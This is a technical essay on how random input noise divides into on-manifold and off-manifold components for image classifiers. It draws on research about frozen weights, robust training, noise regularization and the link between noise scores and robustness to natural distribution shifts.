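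For a given reach, a sphere curves away from its tangent plane as much as any manifold can. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses a formula that defines the reach as the smallest value of ‖p − q‖² divided by twice the distance from q to the tangent plane at p, over all pairs of points p and q on the manifold. So a manifold point at distance s from p is at most s²/(2 × reach) from the tangent plane at p.

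For Gaussian noise, the average of t² is dσ², so the average gap on the sphere is about dσ²/(2R), or 0.14/R for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1. *Curvature-driven manifold fitting under unbounded isotropic noise* (2026) gives the same expression, with mean curvature in place of 1/R, for the error that remains after reconstructing a manifold from noisy points.

The normal part is ten times longer, at 5.5, and would exceed the reach of a sphere with R = 2.5. However, a d-dimensional sphere occupies a flat space of d + 1 dimensions, so only one normal direction points towards its centre, and the noise along that direction is typically 0.1. The other normal directions move the image away from every part of the sphere. Noise shorter than the reach guarantees a clean split, but random noise can often exceed the reach safely. A manifold that bends in many normal directions at once would tolerate less noise.

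Nobody knows the reach of the manifold of natural photographs. Koulakis and Seibold could measure reach and curvature accurately because they generated their own families of pictures by shifting, scaling and rotating simple shapes or photographed objects in small, regular steps. Their method works only up to four or five dimensions. They found that curvature estimates start to oscillate when the steps get very fine, because neighbouring pictures then differ mainly in how the edges fall on the pixel grid.

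As a rough example, shifting a white 8 × 8 square one pixel to the right on a black background turns one column of eight pixels white and another black, so the image moves by √16 = 4. The next shift changes a different set of pixels, so it is perpendicular to the first. The path thus turns through a right angle about every 4 units, like a circle with a radius of about 2.5. Most photographs have softer edges and would turn more gradually. At σ = 0.1, a tangent step of 0.53 ends outside such a circle by only about a tenth of the step's length. At σ = 0.5, the step would be 2.6 long and end 1.1 outside the circle, so the tangent space would no longer approximate real changes in the picture well.

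### Halving the noise

The split of the noise into d/D and the rest is exact at any σ. Using it together with derivatives also requires the network's output to change in proportion to the noise. For a single output f, the change is approximately

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the D × D matrix of second derivatives. Averaged over isotropic noise, the first term is zero and the second is (σ²/2)·trace(H).

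The trace of the Hessian is the sum of the second derivatives along any D perpendicular directions, so we can choose d tangent directions and D − d normal ones. For CIFAR-10, that gives 28 tangent terms and 3,044 normal terms. The average shift in the output therefore mostly reflects how the network curves in normal directions, unless its second derivatives are much larger in tangent directions. Unlike energies, second derivatives can be negative, so the terms can cancel and the tangent terms' share of the trace need not lie between 0 and 1.

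The second-order term can be large even when the network looks almost linear along each direction, because it sums the curvature over all of them. Suppose that the gradient has length 1 and the second derivative is 0.01 in every direction. At σ = 0.1, the gradient term typically changes the output by 0.1. Curvature adds only about 0.00005 along a single direction, but it adds about 0.15 over 3,072 directions, more than the gradient term.

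We can avoid computing the Hessian by comparing the network's responses to noise of two sizes. For many images and many draws of a noise vector δ, we measure how much a continuous output (a class score, for example, but not accuracy) changes under δ and under δ/2. We then compare the root-mean-square changes, since the change for any single draw may be close to zero by chance. Halving the noise halves the root-mean-square change if the network responds linearly and quarters it if the second-order term dominates.

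One can also separate the gradient and second-order terms for a single draw. If the change is 0.30 for δ and 0.12 for δ/2, the second-order part of the 0.30 is 2 × (0.30 − 2 × 0.12) = 0.12, and the gradient part is 0.18. Another way is to average f(x + δ) and f(x − δ) and subtract f(x), which cancels the gradient term. The test also works for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. These networks are made of flat pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, but they still bend where the pieces meet.

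If the test fails, one can keep halving σ until it passes, but σ may then be smaller than the thickness of the data, in which case more of the noise counts as tangent. Someone who needs a fixed σ, for example to report accuracy at σ = 0.1, can still use d/D to describe the noise but cannot use the gradient to predict its effect.

The test mostly checks normal directions because most of the noise lies in them. A network whose response to slight changes of pose is strongly nonlinear could easily pass if its response to speckle is larger and nearly linear. Detecting this requires repeating the test with noise projected onto the tangent space.

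## From the noise to the network's response

The ratio d/D describes the noise before it enters the network. The network then amplifies some directions and damps others. On CIFAR-10, the 0.91% of the noise energy in tangent directions can therefore cause much more or much less than 0.91% of the change in the output.

### Splitting the response

Let J_T = JP be the part of the Jacobian that acts on tangent directions and J_N = J(I − P) the part that acts on normal directions, so that J = J_T + J_N. Since P² = P, the product J_T J_Nᵀ = JP(I − P)Jᵀ is zero, and the squared norms of the two parts add up to ‖J‖². The expected squared change in the output under small isotropic noise, σ²‖J‖², therefore splits in the same way:

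E‖Jδ‖² = σ²(‖J_T‖² + ‖J_N‖²)

The tangent share of the response, α, is the first term divided by the sum. The noise level cancels, and neither d nor D appears in the ratio.

With a single output, α can be far from d/D. To first order, the output changes by gᵀδ, so only the noise's component along the gradient g has any effect. For the same noise, α is 1 if g is tangent to the manifold and 0 if g is normal to it. In the tangent case, the 99% of the noise energy that is normal has no first-order effect.

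For Gaussian noise, the tangent and normal contributions to gᵀδ are independent, with variances σ²‖Pg‖² and σ²‖(I − P)g‖². In a single draw they may have opposite signs and partly cancel, so α is a share of the average squared change, not of the change in one noisy image.

### The break-even ratio

Call ‖Jv‖² the squared gain along a unit vector v. It is the squared change in the output per unit of squared movement along v. Adding up the squared gains along d perpendicular tangent directions gives ‖J_T‖², and the D − d normal directions give ‖J_N‖². If r is the average squared gain per tangent direction divided by the average per normal direction, then

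α = rd / (rd + D − d)

When r = 1, α equals d/D. Tangent and normal directions contribute equally when r = (D − d)/d, which for CIFAR-10 with d = 28 is 3,044/28, or about 109. Because r is a ratio of squared gains, a step along a typical tangent direction must then change the output about ten times as much as a normal step of the same length.

| Images and estimate of d | D | d | Break-even ratio of squared gains | Break-even ratio of gains |
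|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, local PCA | 3,072 | 9 | 340 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, maximum likelihood | 3,072 | 28 | 109 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, PCA with 95% of variance | 3,072 | 216 | 13 | 3.6 |
| MNIST, maximum likelihood | 784 | 13 | 59 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, highest maximum likelihood estimate | 150,528 | 43 | 3,500 | 59 |

An α above d/D means the network is more sensitive along an average tangent direction than along an average normal one. Tangent directions cause most of the response only if α is above one half. With d = 28, a CIFAR-10 classifier whose squared gain is ten times higher along tangent directions has an α of only 8.4%. It has clearly learned to respond to the manifold, but more than nine tenths of its response to random noise comes from normal directions. If the squared gain is 1,000 times higher (r = 1,000), α is 90%.

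A measured α gives r = [α/(1 − α)] × [(D − d)/d]. On CIFAR-10, an α of 10% gives r ≈ 12 if d is 28. Both α and d should come from the same estimate of the tangent space, because a larger estimated tangent space contains more of both the gradient and the noise.

Changing the image resolution can change d/D without changing α. Suppose we enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 64 × 64 by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, and adapt a classifier to them by averaging each block before the first layer. The noise's tangent share, d/D, falls from 0.91% to 0.23%. The averaging divides the squared gain by four along every direction inherited from the small images, both tangent and normal, and the 9,216 new directions have no effect on the output, so α stays the same.

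### Weights that training does not change

A trained network responds to perturbations along normal directions, even though the data do not vary along them. This is partly because of how gradient descent updates the first layer.

A neuron in a fully connected first layer computes wᵀx + b, a weighted sum of the input plus a constant called the bias. The training loss depends on w only through this sum, so for a single training image x, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is a multiple of x. Each training step therefore adds a combination of training images to w. If a direction v is perpendicular to all the training images, vᵀw keeps its random initial value throughout training.

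In MNIST, for example, some pixels at the edge are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. The gradient for a weight on such a pixel has a factor of 0, so the weight never changes during training. This does no harm on clean digits, where the weight is also multiplied by 0. But when Gaussian noise makes the pixel nonzero, the neuron multiplies the noise by the weight's random initial value and passes the result on.

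He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, proved that these weights stay fixed in ReLU networks of any depth, under both full and stochastic gradient descent. They also took an MNIST classifier with 98.14% test accuracy and changed its trained first-layer weights along the direction in which MNIST varies least. The variance in that direction is more than 10¹⁶ times smaller than the largest. However much they changed the weights, the network's score for the digit 2 stayed the same on the original image. It changed only when they also moved the image along that direction. The altered networks would therefore have the same training loss and accuracy on clean images, but different responses to noise.

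The border pixel's weights stay fixed, but the network's response to that pixel changes during training because the later layers that multiply it are trained. He et al. show this in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. Depending on the initialization, training can increase or decrease the overall response in normal directions.

The exact result does not fully hold for convolutional layers or the Adam optimizer. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so no weight belongs to a particular border pixel. Its weights stay fixed only along patterns that are perpendicular to every patch of every training image, and there may be none. Adam rescales the update of each weight separately. It does not change the weight on an always-black pixel, because that weight's gradient is exactly zero. But its updates are no longer combinations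 of training images, so it can change w along other normal directions.

Photographs have few, if any, directions of exactly zero variance. In CIFAR-10, the first 216 principal axes hold 95% of the variance and the other 2,856 hold 5%, so an axis in the second group has on average about 1/250 of the variance of one in the first. For a linear model with squared error, each training step of size η multiplies the remaining error along an axis of variance s² by 1 − ηs². Training therefore adjusts the weights along the low-variance axes about 250 times more slowly on average, and many of them barely change in a run of ordinary length.

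Weight decay, also called L2 regularization, shrinks the leftover part of the weights. It penalizes the squared size of the weights with strength λ, so each step also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The gradient of the loss counteracts this shrinkage along tangent directions, but nothing does along a frozen direction, so after T steps the leftover part shrinks to (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of its initial size (the raised T is an exponent). With the common settings η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it takes 20,000 steps to fall to 37% and about 92,000 to fall to 1%. So a network trained briefly with weight decay can still have much of its initial normal response.

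### How large the leftover response is

Melamed and colleagues calculated the size of this response in a simplified setting. The data lie exactly on a flat d-dimensional subspace through the origin. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and a single output, whose sign decides between two classes:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢᵀx)

They draw each coordinate of each wᵢ from a Gaussian with variance 1/D, a standard choice, and set each uᵢ to +1/√m or −1/√m at random. Gradient descent then trains the wᵢ on the logistic loss, while the uᵢ stay fixed.

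Let x₀ be any point on the subspace, and let k be the number of neurons that are active there, meaning that wᵢᵀx₀ is not negative. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−(D − d)/16) over the initialization,

‖(I − P)g‖ ≥ √( k(D − d) / (2mD) )

The gradient at x₀ is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons. Its normal part is the same sum over the normal parts of the wᵢ, which are still the Gaussian vectors drawn at initialization. The choice of active neurons does not depend on these normal parts, because neither x₀ nor any training point has a normal component. The sum is therefore Gaussian, with variance k/(mD) in each of D − d directions, and its average squared length is k(D − d)/(mD). By the theorem, the actual squared length almost never falls below half of this average.

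With CIFAR-10's dimensions and half of the neurons active, the normal part of the gradient is typically about 0.70 long, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.50. The tangent part can be much shorter. This network has no biases, so its score at x₀ equals gᵀx₀. For an image vector of length 30, a tangent gradient of length 0.1 is enough for a score of 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence, and α is then about 2%. At initialization α averages d/D, because the random weights have no preferred direction. In this setting, training raises α only by lengthening the tangent part, which would have to reach about 0.70 for α to be 50%.

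The bound grows with the fraction of directions that are normal, (D − d)/D. When d is much smaller than D, this fraction is close to 1, so reducing d further barely affects the total normal response. The initial scale of the weights matters more. If each coordinate starts with a standard deviation of β, then with the same probability the normal part is at most β√(2k(D − d)/m). Choosing β = 1/(D√2) instead of 1/√D brings this bound below 1/√D, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10. Weight decay has the same effect as multiplying the initial normal weights by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ.

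Melamed and colleagues tested both remedies on small problems. In one, seven points lie on a line in the plane, and a two-layer network with 100 neurons learns to classify them. With default settings, the decision boundary runs close to the line, so a short step off it changes the predicted class. Dividing the initial weights by three moves the boundary much farther away, and so does adding weight decay. The researchers trained both layers of these networks, and a five-layer network gave similar results.

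A larger experiment used MNIST images projected onto their first 32 principal axes, which puts them exactly on a flat subspace. For 200 images, the researchers searched for a small perturbation that changed the class predicted by a three-layer network. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the required perturbation longer when it had to be perpendicular to the subspace, but barely changed its length when it had to stay within the subspace. This is expected if sensitivity in normal directions comes from the initial weights and sensitivity in tangent directions comes from training.

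The paper also proves that a single normal direction can flip the class of any point on the subspace. Unlike Theorem 4.1, this result requires D − d to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²D), which allows at most eight hidden neurons with CIFAR-10's dimensions.

### Does the response vanish at convergence?

Haldar and colleagues object that the frozen weights matter only because training stops early. They rely on a known theorem about gradient descent with the logistic loss. Once a ReLU network fits its training data well enough, its weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to a solution in which each first-layer weight vector is a combination of training images. If every training image lies on the subspace, so does every such combination, and the normal part of the limiting direction is zero.

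Both results are correct. The frozen part keeps its size while the rest of the weights grow, so its share tends to zero and α tends to 1. But this growth is very slow because the slope of the logistic loss shrinks from about 0.047 at a score of 3 to 0.000045 at a score of 10. In Melamed and colleagues' network, where only the first layer trains, each further unit of score takes roughly 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Raising the score from 3 to 30 would make a tangent gradient of 0.1 comparable to a normal one of 0.7, but it would take hundreds of billions of times as long as reaching 3. The finite-training result is therefore more relevant for ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size.

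Haldar and colleagues' more important point is that normal sensitivity can remain at convergence for a different reason. In their model, the data form several clusters, which are parallel d-dimensional patches shifted relative to each other by random offsets in the D-dimensional space. Suppose all the cat pictures in a data set came from one camera and all the dog pictures from another, and each camera adds its own faint, fixed pattern. Small changes to a cat don't make the pattern stronger or weaker, so the pattern is a normal direction at each cat picture. But it identifies the class. The training images contain it, so the first-layer weights acquire a component along it, and this component remains at convergence.

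They call these components "volatile biases" because, on clean data within a cluster, the components only add a constant to each neuron's sum, like the ordinary bias b. Noise or a deliberate perturbation along an offset changes this constant and therefore the output.

According to the theory, this also does not reduce clean accuracy. If a new point belongs to one of the clusters and is not too far from its centre, the converged network classifies it correctly with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−D/16), which approaches 1 as D grows. Haldar and colleagues found similar results when they trained the same type of network on photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated d stayed between 21 and 23 while D rose from 12,288 to 307,200, and accuracy was about 99% at all three sizes, yet small worst-case perturbations did more damage at higher resolutions. High test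 accuracy therefore does not indicate how strongly a network responds in normal directions.

The two explanations predict different effects from changing the initialization. When Haldar and colleagues shrank the initial weights to 1% of their usual size in a simulation with offsets, the network became only slightly more robust, and its vulnerability in normal directions was similar. Strong weight decay gave the same result. In the MNIST experiment of Melamed and colleagues, by contrast, a smaller initialization made the network much more robust. The results probably differ because projecting MNIST onto 32 axes removes any offset outside those axes, which leaves only the frozen weights to produce a response there. To find out which source dominates in a particular network, one can retrain it from a smaller initialization and see whether the normal response shrinks in proportion.

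*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, a 2024 follow-up by Haldar, Xing and colleagues, treats the same question for data with some thickness. Here, on-manifold directions are those with high variance, and off-manifold directions are those with low variance. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, the number of training steps needed along the low-variance directions grows with the square of the ratio of the high to the low standard deviation. If the data vary 30 times less along one direction than along another, the weights along the first need about 900 times as many steps.

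Slow learning matters most when the classes overlap along the high-variance directions. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but a hummingbird has shorter wings than some insects. The presence of a beak varies little but distinguishes the rest, so a good classifier has to respond to this normal direction. Gradient descent learns to use the beak more slowly than wing length, and in the meantime the boundary passes close to some of the animals. Further training should make the classifier depend more on the beak, which lowers α but makes it more robust, so a low α is not always a defect.

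The follow-up tested this by training networks far longer than usual. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy on clean images barely changed after that, but accuracy under worst-case perturbations kept rising for up to 1,000 epochs. It rose faster with an optimizer that adjusts its step size to the curvature of the loss in each direction. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales the activity of each layer, did not improve.

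The direction of these results is stronger evidence for the theory than their size. After 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, the network classified about 60% of the perturbed images correctly, compared with the 47% that the paper cites for a network trained specifically to resist such perturbations. But very long training makes the loss almost flat around each image, which can make a gradient-based search for perturbations fail, so some of the apparent gain may come from a weaker search.

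Longer training does not always reduce normal sensitivity either. He et al. consider linear regression in which the labels depend only on the tangent coordinates but the data have a small random thickness s. With N training examples, the best-fitting weight on the normal coordinate is of order 1/(s√N), because a thin coordinate needs a large weight to fit chance correlations with the labels. For s = 0.01 and N = 1,000, this is about 3. Gradient descent takes on the order of 1/s² steps to reach this weight, so stopping early keeps the normal weight smaller, unless it was already large at initialization. When N is much larger than 1/s², which is 10,000 here, the best-fitting weight is small and longer training helps.

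### Alignment in hidden layers

The same update rule implies that whatever a layer learns must lie along its training inputs. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) apply this to hidden layers in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*. They study how brains might estimate gradients by adding noise to the activity of neurons and correlating that noise with changes in the output. For a hidden layer, the ambient dimension D is the number of neurons, and the manifold consists of the activity patterns that the data produce. The Jacobian from that layer to the output has the next layer's weights as a factor, so its rows are combinations of past activity patterns, plus a remainder from initialization.

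As a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a relatively small number of the principal axes of each hidden layer's activity came to account for a large part of the squared Jacobian norm. The network's response is spread evenly over all directions at initialization, but training concentrates it in fewer directions, so α rises above d/D.

Their analysis also shows why it matters whether α exceeds d/D. After k noise samples, the expected squared cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is approximately k/(k + D + 1) for isotropic noise and αk/(k + d + 1) for noise restricted to the manifold. With few samples, restricted noise gives the better estimate whenever α exceeds d/D. With unlimited samples, isotropic noise recovers the whole gradient, while the squared cosine for restricted noise cannot exceed α. In their first hidden layer, D is 16,384 and they kept 512 axes, so d/D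 is 3.1%. Learning with restricted noise approached the accuracy of ordinary training and clearly beat isotropic noise, which is indirect evidence that α is above 3.1%. For tangent directions to account for most of the response, α would have to exceed 50%, which requires a squared gain more than 31 times higher along the retained axes than along the others.

Kang and colleagues add a caveat that brings their results closer to those of Melamed and Haldar. Capturing a given fraction of the Jacobian takes substantially more axes than capturing the same fraction of the activity, so much of the response depends on axes along which the activity varies little. They explain that the weights reflect activity from throughout training, whereas the axes come only from current activity, and that the later layers also reweight the axes according to their own training history. Isotropic noise perturbs these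 low-variance axes as strongly as any others.

The manifold used by Kang and colleagues is also larger than a tangent space, because its principal axes span the activity for the whole data set, including the differences between classes. They therefore count a response to the offset between two clusters as aligned with the manifold, while Haldar and colleagues count it as off-manifold. If the retained axes contain the tangent space at an image, the α computed from them is an upper limit on the share of the response at that image that lies in the tangent space.

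## Reading a score for robustness to random noise

Suppose a paper reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier labels 94% of the clean test images correctly, and 80% after the researchers add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of the 80% figure is only about 0.4 percentage points, so it is a reliable estimate of how the classifier will do on similar photographs with the same noise. It doesn't show whether the classifier will also cope with a new pose or dimmer light, because noise of this size barely changes pose or lighting.

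### How much the noise changes the scene

Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves the image by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves it about as far but hardly changes its overall brightness, because the random increases and decreases mostly cancel. The average of 3,072 independent pixel changes has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3,072 = 0.0018, which is less than half a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Noise would need σ = 5.5 to vary the overall brightness by 0.1, which is enough to hide the picture.

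The result is similar for movement. In the earlier example of a white square, a one-pixel shift changes the image by a distance of 4. The noise typically has a component of 0.1 in that direction, a fortieth of the shift.

A classifier can therefore pass the noise test and still fail when the lighting changes. In the extreme case of a score that depends only on overall brightness, brightening the image by 0.1 changes the score 55 times as much as the noise typically does, although both perturbations have the same length.

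A poor result is just as ambiguous, because most of the damage comes from speckle if α is 2% and from the small tangent part of the noise if α is 90%.

*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compares perturbations of equal energy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Independent pixel noise typically lowered accuracy sooner than perturbations that stayed within the "image subspace". This is consistent with networks being fragile in directions in which the data do not vary. However, the subspace seems to come from the rows and columns of each image, so it only roughly approximates the tangent space.

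### Comparing two classifiers

A model may score higher on noisy images simply because it is a better classifier overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. One falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a harder one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the harder test, but it loses 14 points and the first loses 5.

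They correct for this with a quantity they call effective robustness. They fit a curve to the results of many ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the harder test from accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is the number of percentage points by which it exceeds this prediction. The same correction works for noise, by plotting noise accuracy against clean accuracy for ordinary models and checking whether the new model lies above the trend.

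Which of two networks is more accurate can also depend on σ. In the comparison of perturbations above, networks with batch normalization often stayed accurate at low noise levels and then dropped sharply, while matched networks without it declined more gradually. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports similar changes of rank when the contrast of ImageNet images varies over seven levels, and notes that a single averaged score hides them. A curve of accuracy over several values of σ is much more informative than one number.

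### What robust training changes

Srinivas and colleagues measured the tangent and normal responses separately in ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. To estimate the tangent space, they also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers (here 128) and reconstructs the image from them. Small changes to those numbers alter the reconstruction along 128 directions, which they used as the tangent space at that image. They then projected random noise onto either the tangent or the normal directions and measured how far a perturbation of fixed length moved the classifier's output.

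They trained the classifiers with three methods, each over a range of strengths and with ten random seeds:

- Gradient-norm regularization adds a multiple of the squared input gradient to the training loss.
- Randomized smoothing, as they use it, trains on images with added Gaussian noise.
- Adversarial training uses images with a perturbation of limited length that a gradient-based search has chosen to increase the loss.

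All three methods gave the same pattern. With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to a normal perturbation than to a tangent one of the same length. As the training became stronger, the normal response fell steadily until it was below the tangent response, which stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, the tangent response fell too, and test accuracy dropped steeply with it.

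Srinivas and colleagues call these stages weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. "Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier given the true data distribution. They argue that benchmarks should distinguish tangent from normal robustness, and that a classifier should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal one.

The meaning of an improved noise score depends on how strong the robust training was. After moderate training, the network has probably become less sensitive to speckle without changing much in its response to pose or lighting. After very strong training, it may also have stopped responding to differences that separate one category from another.

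Because the perturbations have equal length, the experiment compares only average directions. At the strength where the two responses are equal, α is only 128/3,072 (4.2%). The tangent response would have to be nearly five times the normal one for both to contribute equally under isotropic noise. The result also depends on the autoencoder, since any fine texture it fails to reconstruct counts as normal.

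### Why an isotropic penalty mostly removes the normal response

It is a little surprising that methods which treat all directions alike should have such unequal effects. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with gradient-norm regularization. For a single output with gradient g, the training objective is the average over images of

loss + λ‖Pg‖² + λ‖(I − P)g‖²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The loss depends only on the outputs at training images, which lie on the manifold. A classifier must give different outputs to cats and dogs, so its output has to change somewhere along the manifold, and shrinking the tangent gradient Pg eventually makes it fit the data worse. Shrinking the normal gradient leaves the outputs at the training images as they were. The optimizer can therefore reduce the normal term at no cost, but has to trade the tangent term against the loss.

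If the argument is right, a lower tangent response should come with higher training loss and lower test accuracy. The accuracy curves are consistent with this.

This argument is not a proof, as Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that a network can adjust its tangent and normal gradients independently, although the same weights produce both. It also assumes that normal directions carry no information about the category. When classes differ by a normal offset, like the camera patterns in the previous section, a network that stops responding to that offset loses information that helps it tell them apart.

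An ideal classifier does not respond to every tangent direction either. If the background of a photograph varies independently of the animal in front of it, changing the background is a tangent direction that the classifier should ignore. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of the image the signal and the rest the distractor. They compared sensitivity to the two using MNIST digits with a letter A placed at random above or below them, adding noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary ResNet18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. A large tangent response is therefore not good in itself, because it may be a response to the background.

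### Training with noise

Many networks with high noise scores have trained on noisy images. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what such training does when the noise is small. Let t be the target for an image x and f(x) the network's output, and take half the squared error as the loss. Expanding f to second order and averaging over noise of variance σ² gives

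E ½‖f(x + δ) − t‖² ≈ ½‖f(x) − t‖² + (σ²/2) [ ‖J‖² + Σₖ (fₖ(x) − tₖ) trace(Hₖ) ]

where Hₖ is the Hessian of output k. (Bishop prints the last term with an extra factor of ½, which makes no difference because the term drops out.) The best possible output without noise is the average target for that image. With noise, the best output differs from this average by an amount of order σ². The average of fₖ(x) − tₖ over the targets is then also of order σ², and multiplying it by the σ² in front makes it negligible. What remains is a penalty of (σ²/2)‖J‖², the squared Jacobian norm.

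The result requires small noise, a network flexible enough to reach the average target, and enough data to average over. It also applies only to the network that minimizes the error, and training may stop well before that point. On images, the noise can be too large even at σ = 0.1, as in the earlier Hessian example.

Classifiers are usually trained on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. Bishop derives a penalty for this case too, in which the squared gradient of each output probability y has the weight 1/(y(1 − y)). If y is a sigmoid function of a score, the equivalent weight on the score's squared gradient is y(1 − y), which is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and about 0.01 when y is 0.99. Training with small noise therefore only weakly penalizes the score's gradient at images that the network already classifies with confidence.

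The penalty weights all D directions equally, so most of it comes from the normal part of the Jacobian unless the network is already much more sensitive along the manifold.

A linear model shows what happens as the noise grows. Suppose the input coordinates vary independently, with standard deviation s along one of them, and the output is a weighted sum. Under input noise of standard deviation σ, the weight that minimizes the squared error is s²/(s² + σ²) times the weight without noise. At σ = 0.1, a coordinate with s = 1 keeps 99% of its weight, one with s = 0.03 keeps 8%, and one that never varies keeps nothing. At σ = 1, the coordinate with s = 1 also loses half its weight. Srinivas and colleagues saw the same order, with the normal response shrinking first and the useful tangent response later.

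Training with noise also shrinks the weights that ordinary gradient descent leaves at their initial values. In the linear model, each training step of size η multiplies such a weight by 1 − ησ². With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the weight falls to 37% of its initial value in about 1,000 steps. Weight decay at the common setting of 0.0005 takes about 20,000 steps to do the same.

### Noise that stays near the manifold

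Bishop's calculation applies to any small noise. Jacobsen and colleagues show that noise projected onto the tangent space gives the penalty (σ²/2)‖Pg‖². This penalty constrains only the tangential gradient, which the data also help determine, and leaves the normal gradient unconstrained.

They compared four ways of adding noise during training. Ambient noise is isotropic, and tangent noise is its projection onto the tangent space. Geodesic noise turns the tangent step into a step of the same length along a geodesic of the surface (locally the shortest path). Brownian noise takes many small random steps along the surface. On each of several surfaces in three-dimensional space, they trained a small network to learn a function from 200 points, or 40 on the most irregular surface. The table gives the test error relative to training without noise, averaged over five runs, with each type of noise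 at its best σ.

| Surface | Ambient | Tangent | Geodesic | Brownian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squeezed sphere | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Deformed sphere | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Thick ring | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Thin ring | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Swiss roll | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Only the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral, shows a clear effect. Tangent noise cut the error by 38% and geodesic noise by 53%, while ambient noise did not help. On the other surfaces, no difference from training without noise exceeds its standard error, which ranges from 0.08 to 0.26.

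The Swiss roll is special because its layers lie close together. Ambient noise can push a point towards the next layer, where the correct output is different, and the network then learns from a wrong example. Jacobsen and colleagues expect larger gains in high dimensions, where ambient noise is almost entirely normal to the manifold. I doubt that this follows from the Swiss roll. In three dimensions, the roll's single normal direction points straight at the next layer, whereas in 3,072 dimensions the noise has a component of only about σ towards any particular neighbour. Ambient noise on images would waste most of its penalty on normal directions but rarely produce a wrong example.

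Tangent noise can also blur the distinction between categories. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks trained with stronger tangent noise gave less certain outputs near class boundaries. These outputs closely matched the probabilities one would calculate for the noisy inputs. The lower certainty is correct because the noise moves some inputs across the boundary.

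### Does noise robustness predict robustness to natural changes?

A natural shift is a change in the test images that doesn't come from editing pixels, such as new photographs of the same categories or the next frames of a video. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and computed their effective robustness to both synthetic and natural shifts. Effective robustness averaged over many synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs.

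Their appendix reports the corruptions separately, in a table that compares Gaussian noise with brightening. Each cell has two correlations because they tested two versions of each corruption, one computed in memory and one read from disk.

| Natural shift | Gaussian noise | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2: newly collected photographs | −0.01, 0.08 | 0.34, 0.56 |
| ObjectNet: objects in varied scenes | −0.13, 0.00 | 0.11, 0.48 |
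| ImageNet-A: photographs that a ResNet50 got wrong | −0.04, 0.07 | 0.13, 0.16 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust: single video frames | 0.41, 0.40 | 0.32, 0.56 |
| YTBB-Robust: single video frames | 0.38, 0.34 | 0.30, 0.39 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust: worst of 20 nearby frames | 0.68, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.22 |
| YTBB-Robust: worst of 20 nearby frames | 0.51, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.15 |

Robustness to Gaussian noise thus barely predicted performance on new photographs, but it was a fair predictor of whether a model gives consistent answers on neighbouring video frames. The first result is partly explained by how little there was to predict, since accuracy on ImageNetV2 followed standard accuracy so closely that effective robustness ranged only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points.

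Objects move slightly between video frames, and these changes are tangent to the manifold, so the video result looks like an exception to the geometry. It probably arises because some models respond less to every change. Adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. But on the difficult frames, the ResNet50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate in the first collection and 0.7 points less accurate in the second than the same network without robust training. This resembles the excessive stage in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where a network becomes steady along the manifold by losing accuracy.

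Training on noise did little to improve robustness to new photographs. Four of the ResNet50s differ mainly in the strength of the Gaussian noise used in training, with σ = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. As σ increased, their accuracy on clean images fell from 75.7% to 70.3%, 64.2% and 53.1%, while their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed between 0.0 and 0.3 points. Most of the models that gained robustness to several natural shifts had trained on much larger and more varied collections of images.

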